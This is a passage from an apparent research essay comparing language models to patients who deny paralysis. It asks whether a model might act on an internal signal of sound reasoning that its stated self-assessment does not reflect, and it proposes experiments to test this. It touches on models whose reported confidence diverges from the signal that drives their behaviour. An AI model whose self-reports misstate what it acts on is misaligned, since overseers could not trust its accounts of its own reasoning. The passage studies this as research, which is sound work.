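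This happens even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Following it changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

Agolli doesn't conclude that the agent should ignore its self-assessment. The agent can still use it to decide which conclusions to check, though it shouldn't use it to decide which to keep. Suppose that the agent can check a conclusion before reporting it, that each check deducts 0.2 points, and that reports are scored in the same way. The agent would score 13 points by reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, and 36.8 by checking them first and reporting only the sound ones.

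The result depends on the numbers. If the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were 1.3 points instead of one, following the self-assessment would do slightly better, and in many jobs mistakes are more serious than that. The signal's AUROC of 0.95 is also very high. Most probes on language models score lower, and researchers usually test them on all of a model's answers, not just those that a reliable critic has questioned.

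Agolli cautions that no current system has been shown to fit the example. Existing studies measure whether answers are correct, but bad reasoning can still produce a correct answer. It also hasn't been shown that a model both uses a signal of sound reasoning to keep its conclusions after a credible warning and lacks access to that signal when it assesses itself.

To test for this, Agolli suggests changing the signal and checking that this changes which conclusions the agent keeps but not how it assesses them. Researchers would then change the evaluator's record, which should affect the self-assessment but not which conclusions the agent keeps when the signal is strong. Gemma 3 27B doesn't look like a promising candidate, because altering its internal confidence changed its abstentions in one experiment and its stated confidence in another, although the two experiments may have altered different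 signals.

The patient with the tray is in some ways a better fit. If the patient acted on what they say, they would take the tray by one end and the glasses would fall.

### A paralysed arm and a doubtful answer

Even if patients and models both had hidden beliefs, these would be about different things. A patient's belief would be about a lasting deficit that affects every task involving the arm, so researchers can look for the same belief in how the patient handles a tray or a glove, and look again the next day. In most experiments on models, the signal concerns a single answer. Researchers can check whether the signal affects the model's stated confidence and whether the model abstains or revises its answer, but these are all responses to doubt about that one answer.

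That doubt also needn't be about the model. A model can be unsure when a novelist was born without representing anything about its own abilities. The patient's error, by contrast, is about the patient. It is also more definite, because complete paralysis of an arm is hardly a matter of degree. A model that states 90% confidence when its internal signal suggests 60% is overconfident, but it isn't denying a deficit as the patient is.

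Quantization changes a model permanently, but the trace it leaves may not indicate a deficit. A closer parallel would be a model that is consistently bad at birth dates, says it is good at them, and still hands most questions about them to a teammate. To show that the model was acting on information about its own weakness, researchers would have to check that it also handed over birth-date questions that looked easy, and that it answered equally obscure questions itself when they were on subjects it was good at.
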